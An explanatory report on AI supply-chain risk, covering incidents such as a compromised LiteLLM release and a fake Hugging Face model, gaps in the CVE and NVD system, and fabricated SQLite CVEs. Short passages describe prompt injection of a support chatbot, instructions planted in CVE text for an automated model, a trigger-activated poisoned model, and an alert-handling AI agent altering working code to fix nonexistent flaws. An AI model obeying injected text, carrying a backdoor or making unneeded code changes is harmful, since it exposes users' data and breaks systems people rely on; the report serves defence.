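# Responding to new risk information in AI supply chains: vulnerabilities, threats and the trustworthiness of sources

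## What an AI supply chain contains and what risk information is

Most organisations that build AI systems rely on other people's work. They take a model that another company trained, adapt it with data that others collected, and run it on software that hundreds of outside programmers maintain. The AI supply chain is the set of all these parts, together with the people and companies behind them. Courtenay Ngo of Microsoft, writing for the industry body SAFECode, defines it as everything that goes into developing, training and running a model. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, describe it as a network of organisations. One organisation is upstream of another if it supplies something that materially enables the other's AI work, and the receiver is downstream. The terms are relative, so a firm that adapts a model is downstream of the laboratory that trained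 it and upstream of whoever downloads the result.

An AI component is any single part used to build an AI system, such as a dataset, model, library, server program or hosted service. Risk information is any report that could change how risky people judge a component to be. Such reports usually arrive when the component is already in use.

In an invented example, an online shop runs a customer-support chatbot (the example system). Its engineers downloaded an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, from Hugging Face, the main model hub (a site for downloading models and datasets). They fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on a public dataset of support conversations. It runs on vLLM, an open-source inference server, which loads the model and answers requests over a network. Every request first reaches LiteLLM, an open-source gateway library that forwards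 it to a model. When the shop's own server is busy, LiteLLM forwards questions to a commercial model over the internet. A small tool lets the chatbot look up orders.

### Who makes the parts

Data comes from more scattered sources than any other part of an AI supply chain. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) divides control over data among creators, who produce or label it; aggregators, who define a collection but may not store it; hosts, who may not know that their files belong to a dataset; and users, who train on it. The shop probably knows which account uploaded its support dataset but not who wrote the conversations in it. Documents that a chatbot retrieves while answering are also data, and they may change daily.

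A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Only a few organisations train large models from scratch, but many people adapt them (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026, *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*). Some publish a whole new model. Others publish an adapter, a small file of extra weights that works properly only with the exact base model it was made for. Both reach users mostly through hubs such as Hugging Face, which held 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*).

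Libraries, such as PyTorch for training, are code that developers call instead of writing their own. They come from package registries, and the most important one for AI is the Python Package Index (PyPI). PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that people create 700 to 800 new projects there every day. A package manager fetches the library a developer names, then whatever that library requires.

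Serving software arrives the same way, or as a container image, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run. It can have many contributors. vLLM's *Release v0.28.0* had 270, 76 of them new to the project. Gateways deserve particular attention because they hold the access keys for every model provider a company uses. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) notes that much of this software is young, changes fast and runs outside hardened production environments.

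An agent is a model that takes actions as well as answering, and it adds another layer to the supply chain. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) divides an agent into a model, a harness (the program that runs the model and carries out its actions), tools, and servers that offer further tools. The makers of these parts range from large vendors to the shop's own staff, who may have written the order look-up tool in an afternoon.

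Hosted services are the only layer that users access without receiving a file. The shop sends a question to the commercial provider and gets an answer back. The provider keeps the model's weights and decides when to replace them.

### How much software this is

Cesarano and Monperrus measured the software part of the AI supply chain. They listed the roles that an AI system has to fill, from training orchestrator to model registry, and had a language model propose open-source projects for each. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as a laboratory's engineering blog, documented its use in production. They checked that every role had at least one project, then fixed each of the 48 remaining projects at a released version. They used each project's own package manager to trace all its direct and indirect dependencies, and counted lines of source code, excluding comments, blank lines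 and generated files.

The 48 projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and directly name 4,664 packages. Their full dependency chains lead to 11,508 packages and another 309 million lines, for a total of about 392 million. Packages that nobody on the team picked contribute nearly four lines for every line in a project that someone deliberately chose.

The total is not an estimate for a typical product. The reference stack fills every role, including data labelling and large-scale training, and the shop's chatbot would need only part of it. The total also omits some dependencies, because Cesarano and Monperrus did not trace the indirect requirements of C and C++ projects and left out dependencies, such as graphics drivers, that load only when a program runs. It counts only software, so it excludes datasets and weight files, however much the system's behaviour depends on them.

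### Four kinds of news

A vulnerability is a weakness in a component that someone could use to break its security. A threat is an actor, a campaign or a malicious artefact that could do harm, whether or not any vulnerability is involved. A compromise is a component or account that an attacker has already altered or taken over. News reports often mix up these terms, which is a problem because the three do not all need the same response.

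On 13 October 2026, researchers at the security firm Check Point published two vulnerabilities in LiteLLM, each with a CVE record, the public entry that identifies a disclosed flaw. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities*, one was a missing permission check that let anyone with an account on the gateway change its configuration and then run code. The other let a user redirect the gateway's outgoing requests and so expose the provider keys. Both were unintentional mistakes in legitimate software, and LiteLLM had corrected them in version 1.83.9. The right response was to update, review who had accounts, and replace the keys if anyone might have gained access earlier.

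Sometimes a flaw becomes public before there is a fixed version to install. *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a critical flaw in LMCache, an add-on for vLLM, that had no fix when the article appeared. The attack works if the LMCache server listens on an address that outsiders can reach, so an operator could still block outside access to that address.

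A malicious artefact has no safe version. In May 2026 someone uploaded a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model, released the month before, to Hugging Face under a similar name and with nearly the same description. Users who followed its instructions ran a script that fetched a password-stealing program. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), the script looked up its next command on a public text-sharing site, so the attackers could alter what victims received without changing the repository. Deleting the download would have achieved little. The security company HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run a file from the repository to isolate and wipe the machine and replace every credential stored on it, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports.

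Another kind of incident is the compromise of an honest supplier. On 21 October, eight days after Check Point's publication, an attacker used LiteLLM's own release process to publish version 1.107.0 with credential-stealing malware inside. According to the company's reconstruction, LiteLLM (2026), a configuration file containing a master key went into a public code repository in May. Staff noticed, removed the file and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter an experimental internal tool and found a login token belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub account, where it keeps its code. The token gave the attacker enough access to switch off the repository's protections.

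The two October stories call for opposite responses. Upgrading protected users from the vulnerabilities, but the newest version contained the malware, so the safe response to the compromise was to go back to 1.106.2. A company that read Check Point's warning, waited a week and then installed the latest release on the morning of 21 October could have installed the malware by following good advice. Going back was not enough on its own. The malicious code ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM, and Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) relays a researcher's advice to treat every credential on an affected machine as stolen.

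New information may cast doubt on a supplier without identifying a component to remove. In July 2026 an attacker broke into Hugging Face with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in its data-processing system, and reached internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face reported no evidence that anyone had altered public models or datasets, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, and it advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity. As far as anyone could tell, the shop's model file was unchanged, but the shop could no longer rely as much on the fact that it came from Hugging Face.

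### Where AI components differ from ordinary software

The three problems described below also affect ordinary software, but they are worse in AI components, where they tend to occur together. In ordinary software, online services change without notice, compiled programs are hard to read, and developers copy flawed code between projects.

An AI system's behaviour can change without a rebuild. A conventional program mostly does the same thing until someone installs a new version, and the installation leaves a record. The example system can start answering differently because the commercial provider replaced its model or someone refreshed the support documents, even though no version number on the shop's side has changed. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% over three months. The case is old and covers one narrow task,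 but customers' own code did not cause the change. Such a change also produces no error message. The system keeps returning plausible answers, and the first sign may be a run of complaints.

A programmer can compare two versions of a script line by line and see what is new, but the same comparison on two weight files gives a long list of changed numbers that reveals almost nothing about what the model will now do. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) attributes this to the way a network spreads its knowledge across all its connections, so that no particular place in the file holds a given behaviour. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, can confirm that a downloaded file is the same one the publisher released. For ordinary software, an outsider can sometimes also rebuild the program from its source and check that the result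 is identical. This check does not work for a trained model, because two runs of the same training procedure on the same machines give different weights. A file with the correct hash can therefore still contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under a chosen trigger.

The third difference is that models have no dependable equivalent of the food industry's batch numbers. As Sheh and Geappen describe it, these let a manufacturer trace a contaminated ingredient back to its supplier, who can then warn everyone else who bought from the same batch. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) looked for models derived from 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged. They found 419, of which the database had flagged 43. One flagged parent, a small text classifier, had 24 derivatives. Its defect was its file format, which can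 run code when a program loads the model. Four of the derivatives had moved to a safer format, but the rest had kept the old one. Nobody had scanned most of the 24, and the warning on the parent's page did not carry over to the derivatives.

A flagged model is not necessarily malicious, since the list includes a test model that belongs to Hugging Face. Nguyen and colleagues could count only derivatives whose makers had named the parent in the model's description, so the true number is probably higher. A file format is also easy to check, because anyone can see it by looking at the file, whereas a flaw that a derived model picked up from its parent's training data would not be visible there. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found over a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion image-text pairs, and recommended withdrawing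 the models trained on it where feasible. Nobody could list those models, because no record connected them to the dataset.

### What each report makes an organisation ask

First reports often contain important errors. On 22 October, LiteLLM suspected that its attacker had entered through a recently patched vulnerability. A day later, the company had traced the entry to an unrevoked key and acknowledged that some of its earlier updates were inaccurate. Basic figures can also be wrong. Infosecurity Magazine reported almost 100,000 LiteLLM downloads a month, while TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* reported more than 90 million. PyPI's figure of 15 to 20 million installations a week supports the larger number.

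An organisation that receives risk information needs to know whether it is affected. Attackers had also put malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI in March 2026. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) put the exposure at about 40 minutes, while PyPI measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. An organisation that installed the library 90 minutes after the upload would have been exposed according to PyPI's figure but not LiteLLM's. LiteLLM's checklist for users was more cautious and covered more than five hours. Lessons from one incident may also mislead in the next. Users of the official container image were not affected in March, but in October the malware was in the container images as well. The library may also be part of another product, in which case the organisation's engineers never knowingly installed it.

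Risk information differs in urgency. In the October compromise, the attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials about four and a half hours after taking them. Removing the package does not disable those credentials. Business Standard's *Hackers target AI supply chains as stolen tokens fuel new cyber threat* quotes a warning from the security firm CloudSEK that copied credentials can stay usable for weeks or months. The permission flaw that Check Point found was also serious, but an attacker first needed an account on the gateway, so an organization with three trusted account holders had more time to respond than one with three hundred.

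The shop can respond to new risk information by updating a library, going back to an earlier version, closing a network address or replacing a key. It cannot patch a commercial provider's model. If the problem is in the weights of its own model, it may have to retrain the model or choose another.

After the March attack, LiteLLM announced a new release process with isolated environments and stronger security gates. By October, a release normally needed approval from a special account locked to a physical device in the company's office. In the week of the October attack, the team had relaxed that rule to publish more often, so any two engineers could approve a release. LiteLLM disclosed this itself and added that an attacker with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway. If that is right, the relaxed rule is less worrying for customers than the fact that an experimental tool held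 a token with the owner's full powers.

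## Public records of software vulnerabilities and their gaps

Most organisations learn of flaws like the two Check Point found in LiteLLM through CVE records, though few of their staff read the records themselves. A scanner, a program that compares installed software with lists of known flaws, downloads the records and raises an alert when it finds a match. The alert depends on several organisations each adding their part to the record, and since April 2026 one of them has no longer added its part to many records.

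### From a report to an alert

In a hypothetical case, a researcher discovers that a malformed request lets an outsider run code on vLLM, the inference server in the example system, and privately tells vLLM's maintainers. They confirm the flaw and prepare a fixed version. The flaw now needs an identifier so that everyone who discusses it knows they mean the same one.

Vulnerability identifiers come from the CVE Program (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which the non-profit MITRE runs and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, sponsors. Most are assigned by CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), organisations that may assign identifiers and publish records within an agreed scope. Microsoft, Oracle and GitHub are all CNAs. GitHub hosts vLLM's code, and vLLM's maintainers can request an identifier from GitHub while they draft their advisory there. A CNA of last resort assigns identifiers for products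 that no other CNA covers (Infosecurity Magazine, *ENISA Joins CISA and MITRE As Top-Level Root in the CVE Program*).

A CNA can reserve an identifier before the details are ready. The later description must give the type of flaw, the vendor and the affected code. The CNA marks the identifier REJECTED if the report is found unsuitable. The record may carry a DISPUTED tag if the vendor contests the flaw.

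The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then copies new CVE records into its National Vulnerability Database (NVD), usually within an hour. An analyst may then enrich a record by adding missing data. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, the analyst reads the linked references, searches the web for more, and assigns the flaw a type from a standard catalogue of weaknesses. The analyst also adds a severity score from 0 to 10 if nobody has supplied one, and writes a machine-readable statement of the affected products and versions. A colleague checks the result. The work relies on public material, and no step requires anyone to run the software to confirm that the flaw exists.

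Besides the NVD, GitHub's advisory database and OSV, a database of open-source flaws that Google started, list flaws by package name and version range. CISA's Vulnrichment project has added scores and other data to CVE records since May 2024. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, runs an EU database. On 3 December 2026 it joined CISA and MITRE at the top level of the CVE Program, where it oversees its own hierarchy of CNAs. All these feeds draw heavily on the same CVE records, so a flaw that appears in three of them may still come from a single report.

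### Two ways to name a product

The scanner on the shop's server has to match a record about LiteLLM to the copy installed there. The NVD identifies products by Common Platform Enumeration (CPE). A CPE name for one LiteLLM release might be `cpe:2.3:a:litellm:litellm:1.106.2:*:*:*:*:*:*:*`, where "a" stands for application and the next three fields give the vendor, product and version. The asterisks mean that the remaining fields can take any value.

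Whoever writes a product statement has to choose a name for the vendor field. LiteLLM's developers publish on GitHub as BerriAI, so "berriai" would be just as reasonable, but a scanner looking for one name will miss the other. NIST keeps a dictionary to settle which name to use. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), analysts spend most of their enrichment time on these product statements. Vendors, including large ones, often get the format wrong when they try to supply their own, and analysts then redo the work. CISA wrote product statements for a few months but stopped in December 2024, partly because they took so long, which left NIST as the only government source.

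A package URL (purl) avoids most of this. The purl for the same release on the Python Package Index is `pkg:pypi/litellm@1.106.2`, which gives the registry, package and version. The package manager already has all three, so nobody has to consult a dictionary. But one program can have several purls. LiteLLM's container image has a different purl from its Python package, and software that never passed through a registry may have no obvious one. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held on 30 July, Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat recommended putting purls for upstream source code into SBOMs (machine-readable lists of a product's parts), so that vendors can trace a flaw in that code to the products they build from it.

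### What NIST stopped doing in April 2026

NIST used to aim to enrich every record, and it mostly kept up until early 2024. It relied almost entirely on one contractor, which became ineligible for the next contract when a larger company bought it in January 2021. NIST's managers knew this by July 2022, but they had no replacement contract until May 2024, three months after the old one lapsed, and the new analysts finished training in November. Meanwhile, CISA, which had supplied about half of the NVD's funding in fiscal year 2023, did not renew its support.

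The backlog was about 13,000 records at the start of June 2024, and NIST publicly promised to clear it by the end of September. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General calculated that meeting this deadline would have required processing about 6,200 records a month, while a fully trained team working on nothing else could have processed around 5,300. NIST never processed more than 5,000 in a month, and by the end of 2025 the backlog exceeded 27,000.

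On 15 April 2026 NIST (2026) announced that it would no longer try. It reported that submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that the first three months of 2026 had brought nearly a third more than the same months of 2025. Its analysts had enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and had still fallen behind. They now give priority to flaws that fall into at least one of these groups:

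- flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which lists flaws that attackers have already used;
- flaws in software that the US federal government uses;
- flaws in "critical software", as Executive Order 14028 defines it.

Every other new record still appears in the NVD, but with the label "Lowest Priority" and no date for enrichment. Anyone can email NIST to request enrichment of a particular record, and NIST will schedule it as resources allow. NIST moved the backlog of unenriched records that the NVD published before 1 March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled", and may return to some of them under the same criteria.

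NIST's target for KEV entries is one business day. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General had applied nearly the same standard to 226 KEV entries from February 2024 to December 2025 and found that NIST missed it for 34% of them. Analysts may do better now that they have fewer other records to work on.

NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score where a CNA had supplied one. This probably matters little to most users, because nearly 80% of the organisations that submit records were already including scores by August 2025, and CISA filled in many of the rest. The product statement is harder to replace. A record outside NIST's priority groups may well have a score but no usable CPE name. A scanner that matches only on CPE will not link that record to any product, so the shop's staff would see what looks like a clean result. *NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD*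 (2026), a post from the vulnerability-disclosure project disclose.io, warns that such a flaw can be invisible to anyone who relies on scanner output.

The April change affects Python libraries less than most software because GitHub and OSV list them by package name. If the shop's scanner reads those feeds, it loses little information about LiteLLM or vLLM. The change has a greater effect on graphics drivers and programs that engineers compile from source.

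### AI components and the "critical software" list

Executive Order 14028's definition of critical software covers any product with at least one of several attributes, such as running with elevated privileges, having direct or privileged access to networks or computing resources, or controlling access to data. It also covers products that directly depend on a component with such an attribute. NIST illustrated the definition with a preliminary list of eleven categories, including operating systems, web browsers, network monitoring and backup software. The list dates from 2021, before most organisations ran language models, and none of its categories concerns machine learning.

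The table compares the list with the parts of a typical AI system. The last column is an inference from the wording, and NIST's analysts may decide differently.

| Component | Closest category on the list | Prospect of enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system, container platform | Operating systems, hypervisors, container environments | Good |
| Gateway such as LiteLLM | Identity, credential and access management | Arguable: it manages accounts and keys, but mainly forwards requests |
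| Inference server such as vLLM | None | Uncertain: it may count as having direct access to computing resources |
| Training library such as PyTorch | None | Depends mostly on federal use |
| Small package deep in the dependency chain | None | Poor |

Small packages are the main concern. The FAQ for NIST's *Critical Software Definition* counts open-source software as critical if it performs a critical function, regardless of how a particular organisation uses it. A product that contains a critical function is critical as a whole, but some of its parts may not be. For example, a logging helper does not become critical because it is part of an access-control server. Few of the indirect dependencies that make up most of an AI stack manage privileges or guard data.

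Many of them could still qualify because of federal use. Agencies surely run PyTorch, and perhaps much of what it installs. But outsiders cannot easily find out what agencies have installed, so the shop cannot predict which records will get a product statement and has to look up the status of each one.

The KEV route works for any software, but only after an attack. CISA recently added a flaw in MONAI Label, an AI-assisted tool for annotating medical images, because there was evidence that attackers were exploiting it, according to NewsBreak's *CISA adds two known exploited vulnerabilities to catalog*. That entry moves the flaw to the front of NIST's queue for enrichment. A hospital that relied on enrichment to learn about the flaw might not have found out until after attackers did.

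### What came after

On 12 August NIST asked the public how it should rebuild the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the request contained 30 questions and set a deadline of 13 October. NIST wrote that periodic scanning and manual remediation were becoming inadequate, and asked where AI could take over. *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (ANSI, 2026) notes that NIST also asked whether current identifiers, product naming schemes and severity scores are still sufficient. The future of CPE, the NVD's product naming scheme, is therefore in question.

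The disclose.io post, written to encourage responses, supports automation only with conditions. A model that writes product statements could produce wrong version ranges at scale, with no sign of uncertainty, and scanners would treat them as fact. Strangers also write the text of CVE records, so someone could plant instructions in a description for NIST's model to follow. The post calls for published error rates and for labels that separate human-reviewed data from generated data. Both seem a small burden compared with the harm they would prevent.

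One response, *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, proposes four structural changes to the NVD and the wider CVE system. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek wrote it for the Institute for Security and Technology and the Software Safety Institute. NIST does not appear to have announced a decision since the deadline passed.

In September, CISA separately published a framework for what it called the CVE Program's "Quality Era", with measures for governance, participation, data infrastructure and the content of records. So far, CISA is doing more to measure the quality of CNAs' records than to require it. IT Pro's *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (2026) quotes a consultant, Cian Heasley, who expects little to change soon because the framework has no deadlines. Better records from CNAs would ease NIST's problem more than faster enrichment, since the CNA or the maintainer usually knows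 exactly which versions are affected.

### More records, and whether they mean more risk

NIST designed its April criteria for fewer CVEs than 2026 produced. In May the Inspector General's office projected that the year's total would pass 60,000. SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026) reports that the total had passed 67,000 by 18 September and cites a forecast of about 96,000 for the full year. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the count was already above 100,000 by 18 November.

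Taken at face value, these figures mean roughly 7,900 new records a month until mid-September and over 16,000 a month since. Part of that increase may come from differences in counting, because the figure of 100,000 matches one from the security company VulnCheck, while the September total comes from another source. Even so, NIST's highest monthly output is less than a third of the recent monthly rate.

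Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) reports VulnCheck's view that researchers found most of this year's flaws with AI's help. At the July forum, speakers disagreed about how worrying the growth in recorded flaws is. In a talk titled "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled", Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued that CVE is a naming system, so a longer list means that people are documenting more of the flaws that already existed. The number of CNAs has grown, so more organisations now report flaws. Only a small fraction of records ever require urgent action. Robert Hansen of Rude Evidence added that the number of published flaws is increasing much faster than the number attackers use.

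Hansen's claim most needs testing because it implies that the share of flaws that attackers exploit is falling. VulnCheck describes that share as stable at about 1.4%, and has added 1,363 flaws to its own catalogue of exploited flaws this year. If the total number of recorded flaws doubles and the share stays the same, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. A stable share would therefore weaken the most reassuring version of Gamblin's case, though the two sides may be using different definitions of exploitation or different periods, and some of VulnCheck's 1,363 may be older flaws that attackers have only now begun to exploit.

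Publishing a flaw also changes the risk it poses. When VulnCheck disclosed flaws in a controller for supermarket refrigerators, its decoy machines recorded the first attack attempt 1 hour and 40 minutes after the flaws appeared in the NVD. VulnCheck found that the median time from publication to first exploitation, across all exploited flaws, fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. A fuller catalogue helps organisations that patch promptly but may leave slower ones worse off, because attackers read it too.

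Forum participants told the CVE Program of tenfold increases in incoming reports, along with duplicates, missed deadlines and burnout. Several said that obviously bad AI-written reports were disappearing, and that wrong reports now look professional. Someone has to read even an unimportant record to find out that it doesn't matter. Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys pointed out that a minor flaw can become serious in combination with another, which makes it harder to dismiss the many minor records unread. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One described avoiding this sorting by generating fixes with AI, having a person review them, and deploying continuously. About 80% of the generated fixes needed no changes. This approach suits a company with many engineers and its own code, but the shop mostly runs other people's code and has to wait for their releases.

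### AI companies as numbering authorities

The companies whose models find these flaws may soon also assign CVE identifiers to them. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let leading AI companies become CNAs for flaws they discover in other people's products, initially for a six-month trial. They would have to follow the ordinary CNA rules and several additional ones.

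A participating company must have reproducible evidence, and a human must have validated the finding. The company must identify the product by its repository or download location and give the affected versions as precisely as it can. Before assigning an identifier, it must check whether the supplier is a CNA. If so, the supplier is responsible for assigning the identifier. If the product's security policy names another CNA, the company should normally work with that one. Otherwise, it contacts the supplier, who can choose any CNA to assign the identifier. If no CNA has published a record after 72 hours, the AI company may publish one itself.

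Three days is a short time for a volunteer who maintains a library at weekends. Daniel Larson of CISA told the July forum that overloaded suppliers may already struggle to validate findings within the usual disclosure periods. The pilot's rules offer some protection by also requiring companies to follow a documented disclosure process for medium and high-severity flaws and to minimise the time a flaw is public without a fix. It is less clear how a company should balance that second duty against its right to publish after 72 hours, and this will probably depend on the company.

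A company also must not assign an identifier to a flaw that is reachable only in an installation that the supplier does not support or that has no meaningful relevance to real-world security. This rule should reduce noise. For vLLM, it might exclude a crash that happens only with a debugging option no sensible operator would enable.

The programme's board stressed that the pilot stays within existing CNA rules. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 19 August, the board also asked a small group to reconsider scope, duplicate findings and who gets credit. Duplicates seem the most likely source of trouble, because two companies that point similar models at the same popular library may well find the same bugs in the same week.

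### Invented flaws

In the last week of July, dozens of new CVE records described flaws in SQLite, a small database engine built into a great many programs. Python's standard library includes an interface to it, so the shop's servers very probably have a copy. Several records described serious memory errors, and the NVD listed some of them as critical. *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company JFrog tried to reproduce six of them.

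They downloaded SQLite's official source code, switched to the versions named in the advisories, and compiled each in an isolated container with a tool that detects memory errors. Then they ran the attack code from each advisory unchanged, and none of it triggered a memory error. Some of the supposed attacks were not even valid database commands. One advisory attributed the flaw to a function that SQLite's developers added in 2025, long after the supposedly vulnerable version. Another cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that has only 2,706 lines. Another listed a fix in version 3.51.3, but the file it named had not changed since 3.51.2.

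The advisories all came from one newly created GitHub repository. JFrog audited 55 of them and concluded that 54 were entirely made up and one described a real bug. Berger gives detailed tests for only the six SQLite records, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. Hipp (2026), who created SQLite, reported in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* that a random sample had turned up no valid flaw, and that the software company SUSE had checked many of the records with Claude and found the same.

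The fabricated reports entered the CVE list through MITRE's public form, where anyone can describe a flaw without proving who they are. MITRE, acting as an ordinary CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), never contacted SQLite's developers. Coopersmith (2026) explains in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* that MITRE and most other CNAs that assign CVE numbers to flaws in other people's code trust the person reporting, because they often lack the money or software to check. MITRE rejected the whole batch on 31 July, after several outside parties complained.

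Berger partly blames the NVD's decline since 2024, arguing that its analysts used to validate records as well as enrich them. This seems to overrate the old system, because NIST's analysts work from public references, which in this case were the invented advisories. More enrichment would have added detail to the fake records. Red Hat re-examined one of them within a day, but only lowered its score from 10.0 to 7.6. The pilot for AI companies would not have helped either, since its evidence rules apply to participants, not to other people who use MITRE's form.

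A reader can check a suspicious record by starting with the quickest tests. The first is to look at the maintainers' security page. SQLite lists CVEs on its page, and none of the six was there. The second is to look for a link to the code change that fixed the flaw, which a genuine record for a fixed flaw usually includes. An engineer can then open the source code of the named version and look for the function and line numbers, which takes a few minutes and would have exposed most of these six. Running the attack code takes longest and needs an isolated machine. A failed attack is weaker evidence of a false record than a missing function, because a real flaw may appear only under certain settings. JFrog also ran the advisories through a detector of AI-written text, but this is the weakest test because many honest researchers now draft their reports with AI.

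Hipp advised assuming that any new CVE against SQLite is probably fake. That was a fair description of that week, but it would be dangerous as a standing rule because some earlier records against SQLite were valid. Automation can make the opposite mistake of acting on a fake record. Berger warns that an AI agent that handles alerts may try to repair a function that does not exist, and change working code in the process.

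### Flaws with no record

A real flaw can also go unrecorded. Maintainers sometimes fix a security flaw in an ordinary release without requesting a CVE identifier or mentioning security in the release notes, so scanners have no record to match. In 2025, researchers studying model loading, the step at which a hostile file can run code, found such silent fixes in Keras, a widely used library for building neural networks. Anyone can work out the flaw by comparing the old source code with the new, so users who stay on the old version are exposed and receive no alert.

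This weakens the easiest test for a fake vulnerability record, which is to look for the flaw on the maintainers' security page. A flaw's absence from that page is strong evidence against the record if the maintainers keep a full list, as SQLite's developers do, but very weak evidence if they fix flaws silently.

Some records are incomplete. MITRE often enters "n/a" where the affected product should be, according to a participant in the discussion that Hipp started, and JFrog found the same placeholders in some of the fakes. NIST's analysts used to add the product name to such records, but since April they may never do so for those outside the priority groups. Some CNAs have also begun combining several flaws in one record to save time. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 5 August record concern that this disrupts tools that need to identify each flaw separately, and participants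 generally favoured reinforcing the rule of one record per flaw. Eylam Milner of the CNA Echo told IT Pro that some flaws get an identifier almost at once, while others wait weeks or months.

A project can take control of its own records by becoming a CNA, as the developers of the file-transfer tool curl did. This should keep out most records of invented vulnerabilities, because the people who assign the identifiers know the code. It also gives the developers most of the control over which of their own mistakes get a record. Hipp looked at the procedure and declined, saying it was too much process.

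The practical way for a downstream organisation to protect itself against silent fixes is to install new releases routinely, whether or not an alert has appeared. The shop would then get the repairs in Keras or vLLM without knowing it needed them, but it might also install a compromised release like LiteLLM's in October.

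## Recording flaws in models and datasets

The CVE records for LiteLLM's flaws were useful because LiteLLM has numbered releases and its developers could fix the code in a new release. Model weights often have no version numbers, and their publisher may be unable to correct a flaw without retraining the model. A useful record of a flaw in weights or data would need to identify the exact version of the model, list the models derived from it, and include a remedy and a test that other people can repeat.

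Even identifying the affected model or dataset is difficult. "Llama 3.3" could mean any of several files, whereas a hash identifies one downloaded file exactly. A purl can name a Hugging Face repository together with a commit, the saved state that a user downloaded. The CVE Program's *CNA Fall Technical Workshop Meeting Summaries* (2025) explain that CVE records can include purls from version 5.2.0 of the record format, but only without the version part. Versions go in a separate field, usually as a range such as "before 1.83.9", but commits have no such numbering. Hosted models can change while their names stay the same, and a dataset of web links can change even if the list of links does not.

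The example system could have any of these flaws:

- **Code that runs on loading.** The model file carries out an attacker's commands when the server opens it.
- **Prompt injection.** A customer types a message that overrides the shop's instructions and makes the chatbot look up someone else's order.
- **Memorised personal data.** The model repeats a real phone number from the support conversations it learned from.
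- **A poisoned model.** Someone planted examples in the support dataset, so the model recommends a fraudulent website whenever a message contains a certain phrase.

The table gives a judgement of how well a record could describe each one.

| Flaw | Stable name | Repeatable test | Affected derivatives | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code that runs on loading | File hash or framework version | Yes, on an isolated machine | Checkable file by file | Delete the file or update the framework |
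| Prompt injection | Good for an application, weak for a model | Only as a success rate | Unclear, since unrelated models may also fail | Limit what the application lets the model do |
| Memorised personal data | File hash, if there is a file | Often, but the test may reveal the data | Possibly every model fine-tuned from it | Filter the answers or retrain |
| Poisoned model | File hash, if there is a file | Only if someone knows the trigger | Possibly every model fine-tuned from it | Replace or retrain the model |

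### Why loading a model can run code

A serialization format determines how a trained model is saved to a file and later rebuilt from it. Safetensors and GGUF store numbers and descriptions in a fixed layout, so the loading program only reads data. Python's pickle format stores a series of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved object. These can tell Python to fetch a function by name, call it with values from the file, and add the result to the object. The function might rebuild a table of weights, but in a malicious file it might run operating-system commands while the model is still loading.

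Pickle remains common because it can save almost any Python object. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. It found 9,544 pickle-based model files in 929 (9.3%) of the repositories. The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

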